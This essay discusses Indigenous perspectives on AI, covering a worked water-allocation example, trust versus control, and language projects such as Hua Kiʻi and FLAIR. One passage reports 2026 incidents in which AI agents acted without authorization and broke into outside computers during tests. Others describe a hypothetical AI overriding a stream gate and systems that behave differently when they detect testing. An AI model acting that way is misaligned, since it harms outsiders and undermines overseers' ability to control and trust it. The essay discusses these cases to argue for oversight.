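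The description includes no rule for what happens when the four disagree. Heʻe has a lot of power, because AKO-akamai can only use what Heʻe passes on. If Heʻe left out a warning, AKO-akamai and the boy might not know. Engineers could reduce this risk by letting the boy question Aanissin directly and by keeping a record of what Heʻe discarded.

*Constructive Alignment* raises another difficulty. These AIs help form the boy's wishes from early childhood, so his agreement with them is weak evidence that they serve him well. Lewis might answer that nobody forms wishes alone and that Hawaiian families have always shaped what their children want. The boy's community would then have to watch how the AIs influence him, as it would with any adult who helped raise him.

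### An invented case: 100 units of water

In an invented example, a stream in a Hawaiian valley carries 100 units of water a day and needs 40 to stay alive, so people can safely take only 60. A hotel wants 50, households want 20 for drinking and washing, and taro growers want 40, for a total of 110. An AI advises on who should get the water. The example assumes for now that none of the water taken returns to the stream.

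If the hotel operates the AI and the AI follows its operator, the hotel gets 50 units. The households and growers can share the other 50, but that would leave the stream dry. This method settles the question quickly, but it would give a different answer if the growers operated the AI. Speaking to The Good Robot about surveillance cameras, Lewis said a system can work properly from a mathematical standpoint and still have badly biased consequences, because the fault lies in an earlier decision about how to run society. In the valley, that decision was to let the hotel run the AI.

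To sum preferences, the AI needs to measure them. Suppose people's answers show that a unit of water is worth 5 points to the households, 3 to the hotel and 2 to the growers. The highest total is 310 points, with 20 units for the households, 50 for the hotel and 30 for the growers, but this leaves the stream dry. If the AI must protect the stream, the best total is 220 points, with 20 units for the households, 40 for the hotel and none for the growers. An AI that maximizes the total would therefore protect the stream only if people valued the living stream at more than 90 points.

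The allocation depends heavily on the scores. If a unit were worth 4 points to the growers, the protected plan would give them all 40 units and the hotel none. Scores based on what people would pay would favour the hotel, while scores based on what they could not live without would favour the growers. Arista's account of taro as an elder brother suggests that some growers would refuse to give a number.

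Under a human-rights floor, the households get their 20 units first, because the right to water that the UN General Assembly recognized in 2010 covers drinking and washing. The growers may also have a claim if they are Native Hawaiians carrying on a customary practice. The floor does not determine how the rest of the water is divided, and it protects the stream mainly because people depend on it.

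The working group's guidelines start with the valley's community and its relationships. "Do-no-harm" reserves 40 units for the stream, and care for the community supports the households' 20. That leaves the 40 units the growers want. Accountability to an Indigenous community would favour the growers over the hotel, but the guidelines do not give a figure. Some of the growers' relatives may work at the hotel and want it to stay open.

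| Approach | What it settles | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the operator | The hotel gets 50 units | Who should operate the AI |
| Sum preferences | A full division, once everyone has a score | How to measure preferences, and whether the stream has its own claim |
| Human-rights floor | The households get 20 units | How to divide most of the rest, and how much the stream keeps |
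| Relational guidelines | The stream keeps 40 units and the community comes before the hotel | Who speaks for the community, and how to share the last 40 units |

The relational guidelines and the human-rights floor can both be met while the stream carries 100 units of water. They conflict if a drought cuts the flow to 50, because the stream needs 40 units and the households need 20. A strict rule against harming the stream would leave the households with 10 units, while meeting their right to water would leave the stream 10 short. Kinship does not resolve this, because people have duties to the stream, the taro and their own children. The community would need to decide before the drought who gives up water first, and perhaps arrange to bring drinking water from elsewhere.

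A grower would also object to the assumption about returning water. Hawaiian growers often raise taro in flooded fields, and much of the water flows back to the stream. If 25 of their 40 units returned, the growers would use up only 15. The households could then have 20 units, the growers their full 40 and the hotel 25. That would leave 40 units in the stream below the fields but only 15 beside them, so people who know the fish would have to judge whether the fish could get through that stretch.

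This correction comes from asking the growers before building the system, and it improves the result more than any choice of moral theory. That is a practical reason to follow the working group's guideline on local partnership. An engineer who added up people's preferences could also use this information, but might not know to ask for it.

Pluralistic alignment helps less here than with the woman's job. An AI can give each user a different essay on the valley's future, but the users share one stream and need a single way to divide its water. The AI could show everyone several options, explain who loses under each, and let them deliberate. A group like "Quartet" might do this well, with Aanissin comparing past droughts and AKO-akamai rejecting plans that use up the stream. Neither would have the authority to make the hotel accept the result.

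That authority comes from law. In 2000, in a dispute over water from Waiāhole on Oʻahu, the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court ruled that the state holds water in trust for the public. The purposes of that trust include keeping water in its natural state, domestic use and Native Hawaiian customary rights, but not private commercial use, so the hotel would have to justify its share against them. The court thus protected both a stream and people's rights long before anyone proposed an AI to do so.

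### Pechawis's fear and the events of 2026

In his part of the 2018 essay by Lewis and colleagues, Pechawis wrote that he feared AIs "working for governments and corporations" that would carry out economic and military plans based on the values behind genocide and environmental collapse. He thought these AIs would repeat their creators' mistakes with "even less public accountability". He was not worried about a rogue superintelligence like Skynet, the military AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

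In the valley, Pechawis's fear describes an AI that works exactly as the hotel intends. Technical alignment with the operator would not help the growers, and it could make their position worse by removing the errors and delays that give them time to object. Better control over machines therefore cannot remove the danger Pechawis identifies. He proposed that Indigenous people build their own systems and programming languages, and make friendly contact with AIs that others had built.

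In this remark, he does not deny that an AI could act against its makers' wishes, but he gives that danger little weight. Events in 2026 make this position harder to defend. Leading laboratories disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted without authorization. Some had broken into outside organizations' computers during tests. The agents caused harm that their developers had not asked for, so loss of control is no longer only a theme of science fiction. However, they were not the hyper-intelligences he had in mind, and nothing suggests that they meant to destroy humanity.

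The same incidents also support part of his argument. Corporations built these agents, and people outside the companies bore some of the consequences without having agreed to the risk. The public had to rely heavily on the companies to learn what had happened. His warning about accountability therefore applies to agents that disobey as well as agents that obey.

The hosts of The Good Robot went further when they introduced Lewis in 2022, suggesting that mainstream Western ways of building technology might lead to Skynet. This was their summary, and Lewis does not argue for it in the interview. One version of the idea is plausible. A company in a hurry might give an agent a narrow goal and too much access, and the agent might pursue the goal by means nobody approved. But a community that valued reciprocity could make the same technical mistake. If its AI controlled the gate on the stream and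 tried too hard to keep the taro wet, it could open the gate at night and dry out the stream.

### Whether good relations could replace control

Among people, a good relationship often reduces the need for control. A shopkeeper who has worked with someone for ten years may stop counting the till each night. Her trust rests on a long record, some understanding of her colleague's motives, and the fact that the colleague would lose a job and a friend by stealing.

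These reasons for trust are weaker when applied to an AI. Its developer can train it to sound loyal, and an update can change its behaviour overnight. It may also have nothing to lose. If thousands of copies share a flaw, they can all fail in the same way, unlike thousands of shopkeepers. Respect for the machine would not correct any of this, though it might make users more careful.

Kite's account of building a sweat lodge offers a better model of trust, because a person first tends the fire for someone else. The AI in the valley could begin by forecasting the stream's flow. If its forecasts were good for several seasons, the community might let it recommend how to share the water and, if those recommendations were also good, later let it move the gate within a narrow range.

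A good record is limited evidence, since a system may behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it. The community would also need a gate that physically can't take the last 40 units, a way to close it by hand, and a log that the AI can't alter. With those in place, people could safely trust the AI more over time, because a mistake would not kill the stream.

The working group's guidelines depend on such measures. A community can't protect sacred recordings if a stranger can trick its AI into copying them, or hold a system accountable if nobody can stop it. Lewis and colleagues' call for humans in the loop suggests that they think oversight is needed even when relations are good.

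Someone who shares Cria's view might object that gates and logs recreate the relationship of master and slave. But people also restrain those they love, as when a parent holds a toddler's hand beside a busy road. Whether a restraint is justified depends on whom it protects and whether it is relaxed when the danger passes. If AIs turned out to have interests, retraining or deleting them would need a stronger justification than locking a gate. People who already regard AIs as relatives would probably ask for that justification sooner than developers who consider only human preferences.

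It also matters who has control. If only the hotel has a key to the gate, better engineering will make its control of the water more secure. The growers and households would need their own keys and the right to see the log without asking the hotel.

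## What has been built, and what it shows

People in and around the Montreal programs have built small projects, mostly for language, but nobody has built an AI to share out the water of a Hawaiian valley. These projects offer evidence on three claims: that communities can keep control of an AI system and its data, that Indigenous protocol changes how people design software, and that Indigenous knowledge leads to a different kind of machine intelligence. A project can support one claim without bearing on the others. An ordinary chatbot on a tribe's own server, for example, would show only that the tribe can keep control.

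### Hua Kiʻi, a Hawaiian picture dictionary

At the second Honolulu workshop, in May 2019, six participants learned during introductions that they were all working to revive their own peoples' languages. They decided to spend the week building an app together, according to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group.

The engineers Michael Running Wolf, Joel Davison (Gadigal and Dunghutti, from Sydney) and Caleb Moses (a Māori data scientist) wrote the software. Caroline Running Wolf managed the project. Noelani Arista and Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai, a Hawaiian musician and graduate student, supplied the knowledge of the Hawaiian language. The team considered using Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne, but chose Hawaiian out of respect for their hosts.

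They first imagined a headset that would offer Hawaiian stories about the land where the wearer stood. A week was too short for that, so they settled on a picture dictionary for phones. A user photographs an object and gets the Hawaiian word for it. Nāhuewai named the app Hua Kiʻi. *Hua* is short for "word" and also means "fruit", while *kiʻi* means "image" and also "to pluck", so the name suggests a fruit that will go to waste if nobody picks it.

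Davison's interface for the app sends the photograph to a server, where a recognition system that Running Wolf set up returns an English label, such as "fire hydrant". A table that Moses assembled then supplies the Hawaiian equivalent, *paipu kinai ahi*.

The team used an off-the-shelf version of MobileNet, a compact design for image recognition, already trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs of everyday objects. This version can detect up to 90 kinds of object. The team also looked at a model with 1,000 labels, but it labeled dogs by breed, with no general label for "dog", and there wasn't enough time to translate all its subcategories.

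#### What the language keepers changed

Moses wrote a program to fill the table by copying entries from an online Hawaiian dictionary. Arista and Nāhuewai corrected the results and added words the program had not found. Some labels, such as "ski", had no Hawaiian equivalent, so somebody would have to invent one.

The two language keepers could not agree on how to translate "backpack", so they asked Hawaiian speakers on social media. They learned that people from Maui and Hawaiʻi island favoured one set of words and people from Oʻahu and Kauaʻi another, a regional difference that a program would have missed if it only copied the dictionary.

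The team had planned a one-to-one table, which cannot represent such variation. To handle it, their design for later versions lets users suggest another word and explain when it applies. One of their examples is a note that *ʻapu* is only for a coconut cut in half and used as a vessel.

The same design would let users vote for the words they prefer, and the votes would affect a percentage of certainty shown beside each word. That percentage would then combine the software's confidence that the photograph shows a backpack with the popularity of a particular word for it. Speakers from a populous island could also outvote those from a smaller one. Arista wants authority over language to rest on expertise, so she would have reason to object to the feature.

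#### What stayed English

The team described the result as "an English AI app with a veneer of Hawaiian". They replaced written instructions with icons so that learners would not have to read English, but the app could still name only the objects its recognition system covered. COCO's categories include broccoli, surfboards and fire hydrants but not taro, the plant that Arista calls an elder relative of the Hawaiian people, so the app could not teach learners the word for it.

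To fix this, the team would have needed to train its own system on hundreds of photographs of each new object. The members also wanted pictures that showed native plants in context, as Hawaiians see them. The team did not have the time or the images to do this.

Several other parts remained unfinished. The software proposed the five most likely Northern Cheyenne translations of each label, but the team completed only Hawaiian. They also wanted the app to use a phone's location to suggest the language of that territory. This would require digital maps of language boundaries, which often do not exist, and peoples sometimes dispute who belongs where. The method depends on a good dictionary and on experts who can correct it, and some endangered languages have neither.

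Hua Kiʻi mainly tests the claim about design. Arista and Nāhuewai had often worked on projects that brought them in as consultants to approve something already made. They helped choose this project and stayed until the end. Their involvement clearly improved the vocabulary, though a commercial translation team with equally good speakers might have found the same regional differences.

The technical structure gives the claim less support. During the project, the members learned that a Māori app called Kupu already worked in a similar way to theirs. They reasonably took this as a sign that other Indigenous communities could reproduce the technology. The similarity also suggests that their protocol shaped the words and the working relationships more than it shaped the technology. The position paper reports no accuracy figure for their app and no trial with learners.

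### Arista on speech, print and memory

Arista draws larger lessons from the dictionary in *Indigenizing AI*, her essay for the position paper. She considers dictionary definitions static and cut off from history when readers have no other knowledge of the language. She notes that several Hawaiian dictionaries exist, but none has its definitions in Hawaiian. Learners who look up a word therefore have to read its meaning in another language.

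Arista and Caroline Running Wolf write with admiration of Mary Kawena Pukui, the Hawaiian scholar behind the last generation of dictionaries, and their criticism is not aimed at the people who made them. Pukui warned that a person could master all the grammar and a large vocabulary and still miss words "sweetly spoken and sourly meant". A picture dictionary can teach the word for a backpack, but it can't help a learner recognize an insult phrased as a compliment.

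Arista turns to print for better evidence of how people used words. Hawaiians left newspapers, letters, journals, government papers and books, which she calls the largest archive in any Indigenous language in North America. Much of it is chants, prayers and histories that people composed and kept orally before anyone wrote them down. Arista rejects a simple division between oral and written culture because a printed page can preserve authoritative speech.

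Her emphasis is partly practical. By one estimate, fewer than 300 native speakers remained when she wrote, and the language children learn in immersion schools differs markedly from the speech of the elders who taught her. Living elders alone cannot check every word in a new dictionary, so she also counts the dead who left their words in print as advisers. She also believes that words people spoke and remembered carry *mana*, and that using them again lets it continue.

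A language model trained on the archive could learn a great deal about Hawaiian usage, including older expressions that few people now recognise, but Arista asks for more than storage and prediction. Hawaiians traditionally came to know the words themselves by listening, repeating and retaining them in the gut. Arista asks whether computer memory will replace both the elders who hold this knowledge and the relationships through which people passed it on.

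She also worries that digital formats can spread incorrect knowledge faster than anyone can correct it. She proposes bringing in knowledge keepers while engineers are still deciding how to structure the data, and eventually training people in both fields, which no educational path combined when she wrote.

Arista's essay qualifies "Making Kin with the Machines", which she had co-written two years earlier. She writes that it would be remiss to argue for relationships with AI while neglecting relationships within Native communities, including the grief of people who have to learn their own language as if it were foreign. This is one of the position paper's best arguments about what language software is for. If it is right, Hua Kiʻi should be judged by whether its users speak more Hawaiian to each other after a year, and a high recognition score would not be a substitute.

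### FLAIR and the problem of very long words

Michael Running Wolf has since turned from pictures to speech. In 2019 he was a privacy engineer on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. He told the podcaster Kent Bye, in *Using XR & AI to Reclaim and Preserve Indigenous Languages*, that he met Te Hiku Media's engineers at a conference in Hawaiʻi that year and learned they had built a Māori speech recognizer from 300 hours of audio. He called it a miracle, left Amazon and began doctoral research on the subject at McGill University in Montreal.

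Running Wolf's project is First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), part of the AI institute Mila. He announced it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in *First Languages AI Initiative* (Running Wolf, 2023). Its other founders are Caroline Running Wolf, Shawn Tsosie (a machine learning scientist who is Navajo and Little Shell) and Conor Quinn (a linguist).

A new speech recognizer normally needs hundreds of hours of recordings with matching text. Running Wolf told Bye that he works with communities that have only 16 fluent speakers, most of whom can't be expected to spend years recording. Older recordings often exist, but many have no transcripts or are in collections that communities can't access.

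The structure of the languages makes the shortage worse. Many are *polysynthetic*, meaning one word can hold as much information as an English sentence. Running Wolf gives the example of "the red car", which could be a single word that also indicates who owns the car and how far away it is. According to National Research Council Canada's *Toward automatic speech recognition in audio recordings of Indigenous languages*, a typical word in languages such as Inuktut and Cree contains about seven to ten *morphemes*, the smallest units of meaning.

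If a language built words from seven pieces in a row, with ten choices for each, seventy pieces could make ten million words. Real grammars rule out many combinations, but even a large set of recordings would contain only a tiny share of the rest. A system that depends on a fixed list of words will keep receiving words that are not on it.

Running Wolf's team tried the kind of system that had worked for Māori, which is based on a design by the Chinese company Baidu. It failed on the North American languages, and he attributes the failure to how they form words. He concluded that a strategy for one Indigenous language won't necessarily work for another. The failed experiment gives practical support to the working group's guideline on locality.

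#### The method and the missing error rate

FLAIR aims to need far less audio. Mila's *First Languages AI Reality* calls the approach "multifaceted" and names one part, the Minimal Courses that Quinn develops. These are teaching materials that also guide the collection of recordings. One plausible advantage is that a course can introduce the pieces of words systematically. In the invented language above, speakers would then need to record each of the seventy pieces in enough different words, which is far less work than recording millions of words.

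Another part is RAIV, the Recording App for Indigenous Voices. Indigenous students were helping to build it so that communities could record their own speech and keep control of the data, according to the 2023 conference talk *Reclaiming Indigenous Voices*.

The earliest concrete result predates the FLAIR name. In 2021, Northeastern University's *Protecting Indigenous Languages Using Automatic Speech Recognition* reported that Running Wolf's software could recognise single, simple words from some languages. His team had used hundreds of hours of audio from various tribes.

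Running Wolf and Running Wolf (2024) wrote in *Prospects and pitfalls in using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Algonquian revitalization* that FLAIR had developed an approach that "drastically decreases" the data needed. They had begun with Makah and Kwak'wala, two related languages of the Pacific Northwest, and hoped to move on to the Algonquian family. Their abstract gives no figures, and Mila describes the reduction as an aim.

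Press accounts are more enthusiastic. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* describes a portable "language in a box" that teaches a spoken course and can hold different languages. The article credits FLAIR's speech research with allowing human-like conversation, but cites no test. NBCU Academy's *How Indigenous Engineers Are Using AI to Preserve Their Culture* says FLAIR's researchers are building models for more than 200 languages. This is best read as an ambition, since they started with two.

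FLAIR does not appear to have published an error rate for any language, so outsiders cannot tell how well its method works or how much it reduces the audio needed. The project could settle much of this by reporting error rates in a single language after training on one, five and twenty hours of recordings, using test speech from speakers not included in the training recordings.

#### What other teams have measured

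Research by others suggests that the goal is realistic. For SENĆOŦEN, a polysynthetic language of Vancouver Island, *Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a word error rate of 19.34 percent from four hours of audio. Te Hiku Media achieved a lower rate, 10 percent, but had about 5,000 hours of audio by then. The two tests used different languages and kinds of speech, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much additional audio improves accuracy.

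Performance drops quickly with less audio. *Applying automatic speech recognition to Indigenous language documentation*, a project on the Salish language Hul'q'umi'num', used 26 minutes of continuous speech to adapt an existing model, XLS-R. The adapted model got 11.1 percent of characters and 50 percent of words wrong. It had trouble with word boundaries and with consonants that differ only by a catch in the throat.

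The gap between 11 and 50 percent arises because a word is correct only if every character in it is correct. If errors fell at random on 11.1 percent of characters, a six-letter word would be correct about 49 percent of the time (0.889 to the sixth power), and a fifteen-letter word only about 17 percent of the time. Real errors cluster, so these figures are approximate, but they explain why languages with long words look worse on the usual measure. An elder correcting a transcript might therefore have only one or two letters to fix in each wrong word.

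Meta has now attempted the same problem on a much larger scale. Its Omnilingual ASR system covers more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of them, according to company figures reported by The Decoder. At a 10 percent error rate, a fifteen-letter word would be transcribed correctly about one time in five, so a teacher might hesitate to use the transcripts even in a language that meets Meta's threshold.

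Meta's system nevertheless changes the case for FLAIR. If a large company can offer passable recognition with little data, the case for supporting an Indigenous-led project depends less on technical novelty and more on control of the data.

#### Control of the recordings

FLAIR's founders promise agreements that leave each community with the rights to its data and intellectual property. Mila also promises to share everything the project learns, and the tools it builds, as open source. Te Hiku Media refused to release its Māori data openly because large companies would profit most. The two promises are compatible if FLAIR publishes its methods and training software while each community keeps its recordings and the finished model. If "tools" includes the models, a community could lose control of a model trained on its speakers' recordings.

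A signed agreement may still leave out people with a claim. An article in The Logic on efforts to digitise Kwak'wala texts notes that stories in that language pass down through family lines. A council could agree to a project and a family could still object to the use of its story.

The Skobot, a robot with no connection to the Montreal programs, makes it easier for people to withdraw recordings of their voices. Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe roboticist, designed it to sit on a child's shoulder and answer questions about how to say things in Anishinaabemowin. According to Smithsonian magazine, the robot's AI model interprets the question and then plays a recording of a real child's voice. Participants can take back their recordings at any time. Deleting a recording removes it from the robot's answers at once, but does not remove any influence it had on the model that interprets questions.

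The Skobot shows how a commitment to consent can affect a technical choice. FLAIR also tests the claim about control, and its Minimal Courses test whether language teachers can change the design process. FLAIR aims to make a standard technology work for languages that engineers have neglected, so it does not test whether Indigenous knowledge produces a different kind of intelligence. Running Wolf told Smithsonian magazine that the sole objective is "more speakers", but FLAIR has not yet published a count of speakers.

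### Indigenous Pathfinders and the prototypes of July 2026

Arista wanted people trained in both computing and their own cultures. According to NBCU Academy, Running Wolf has estimated that he has come across only about a dozen Indigenous AI scientists from North America, and that one or two Indigenous people complete doctorates in AI and computer science each year. With so few specialists, even a small training program could make a noticeable difference.

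Mila's seven-week program, Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, combines intensive machine learning classes with Indigenous-centred approaches to technology, BetaKit reports. That is enough time for a capable beginner to assemble a prototype from existing models, but far too little to produce a machine learning specialist, let alone someone with the years of language study that Arista has in mind. The program's value therefore depends largely on what participants do next.

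Participants pitched their projects at the Indigenous AI Gathering at Mila in July 2026. Each proposed system would run inside the community it served, with no data leaving the local network. BetaKit describes three of the projects.

| Prototype | Purpose | What local storage would protect | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlens | Analyses the accumulated effects of land developments, using public data | A community's questions and any records it adds | Whether the public data are complete |
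| SAI Cheese | Helps people prevent dental disease | Patients' health data | Whether the advice is correct, and who can open the files |
| Portage | Helps schoolteachers, using a system trained on cultural knowledge | Teaching material that a community does not want to publish | Which teachers may see which material, and when |

The last two columns assess the designs, which nobody at the gathering presented as finished products. They show that local storage matters most for SAI Cheese. Landlens relies on information that anyone can already obtain, so its main benefit would be analysis. A First Nation could use it to argue that a mine, a road and a pipeline, each acceptable alone, together do too much damage to a watershed.

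Keeping Portage's server in the building is a first step, but it doesn't control when stories are shared. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist who works on the Owens Valley Paiute language, told Smithsonian magazine that his tribe tells certain stories only in winter. A local system could still give a teacher one of those stories in June. Ali Lang, who helped create Portage, told BetaKit that its foundation is a step for setting rules on data before anyone uses the platform. If those rules can include seasons and permissions, Portage could do for a classroom what Brown's Basque eel does in virtual reality.

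Running models locally is now practical. A small language model with eight billion adjustable numbers, stored at half a byte each, needs about four gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop can hold. In *An Indigenous AI framework*, McLauchlan (2026) describes the builders' approach as smaller, open-source models that use less energy. The underlying models would usually still come from outside companies, so a community could keep its own data from leaking out and still know little about what data went into the model.

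So far, these prototypes test the claim about control only as designs. BetaKit's account covers what the participants intended and built during the course, but reports no use by a community, clinic or school, and no outside evaluation. Someone could check the main promise quite easily by disconnecting the server from the internet and seeing whether the system still works. A second test would be to monitor its network traffic for attempts to send data out.

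Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, attended the gathering and acknowledged the "scar tissue" that past misuse of data has left between Indigenous communities and the federal government. McLauchlan points out that the federal government has given no concrete details of how it will ensure Indigenous data sovereignty. Even if the builders keep health records on a local machine, they cannot decide what happens to the records that federal departments already hold.

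### What the Abundant Intelligences pods have produced

Abundant Intelligences co-organized the gathering, though FLAIR and Pathfinders belong to Mila. Lewis and colleagues promised that Abundant Intelligences would, over six years, produce imagined futures, design guidelines, AI prototypes that follow those guidelines, training and a research network. The prototypes would be the main test of whether the other work changes engineering.

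The easiest outputs to trace from 2023 to 2026 are papers, artworks and meetings. The papers on abundance and on AI's materials and energy set out concepts. The projects that Jackson 2bears presented in Montreal in August 2026 belong partly to the program and partly to his own organization, so credit for them is hard to assign. In New Zealand, Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa lists a November 2024 event on AI, language, knowledge and power, and its contributors include the Māori scholars Linda Tuhiwai Smith and Pou Temara. This is evidence of a growing network, but the group's page lists no model or dataset.

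The program planned most of its technical work for 2027 onward, so the lack of a prototype would not yet be a failure. One planned line of research, Social-Neuro AI, would use the diversity of Indigenous knowledge systems to model how people draw on their social and cultural surroundings when they learn and decide. This is the closest the program's announced work comes to a direct test of the claim about a different kind of intelligence.

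Kite's work with dreams is an early hint of what such research might look like. She recorded all her dreams for three months, then used machine learning to translate them into the geometric language that Lakota women use in beadwork. She also turned the dreams into a graphic score for the American Composers Orchestra. NBCU Academy presents this as Kite's own art and does not connect it to a pod, although her center at Bard College also hosts a pod.

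Matching descriptions to shapes is a familiar machine learning task, and Kite's project may use a familiar method to learn it. But the project changes what counts as data and what the system is for, because Kite treats dreams as a source of knowledge, as her family does, and uses a Lakota visual language for the output. She told NBCU Academy that she tries to resist the "Western personification of AI", so she does not claim that the software dreams. Lakota women who know the designs could judge whether the shapes make sense, but NBCU Academy describes no such review, and an orchestra can perform the score whether or not they do.
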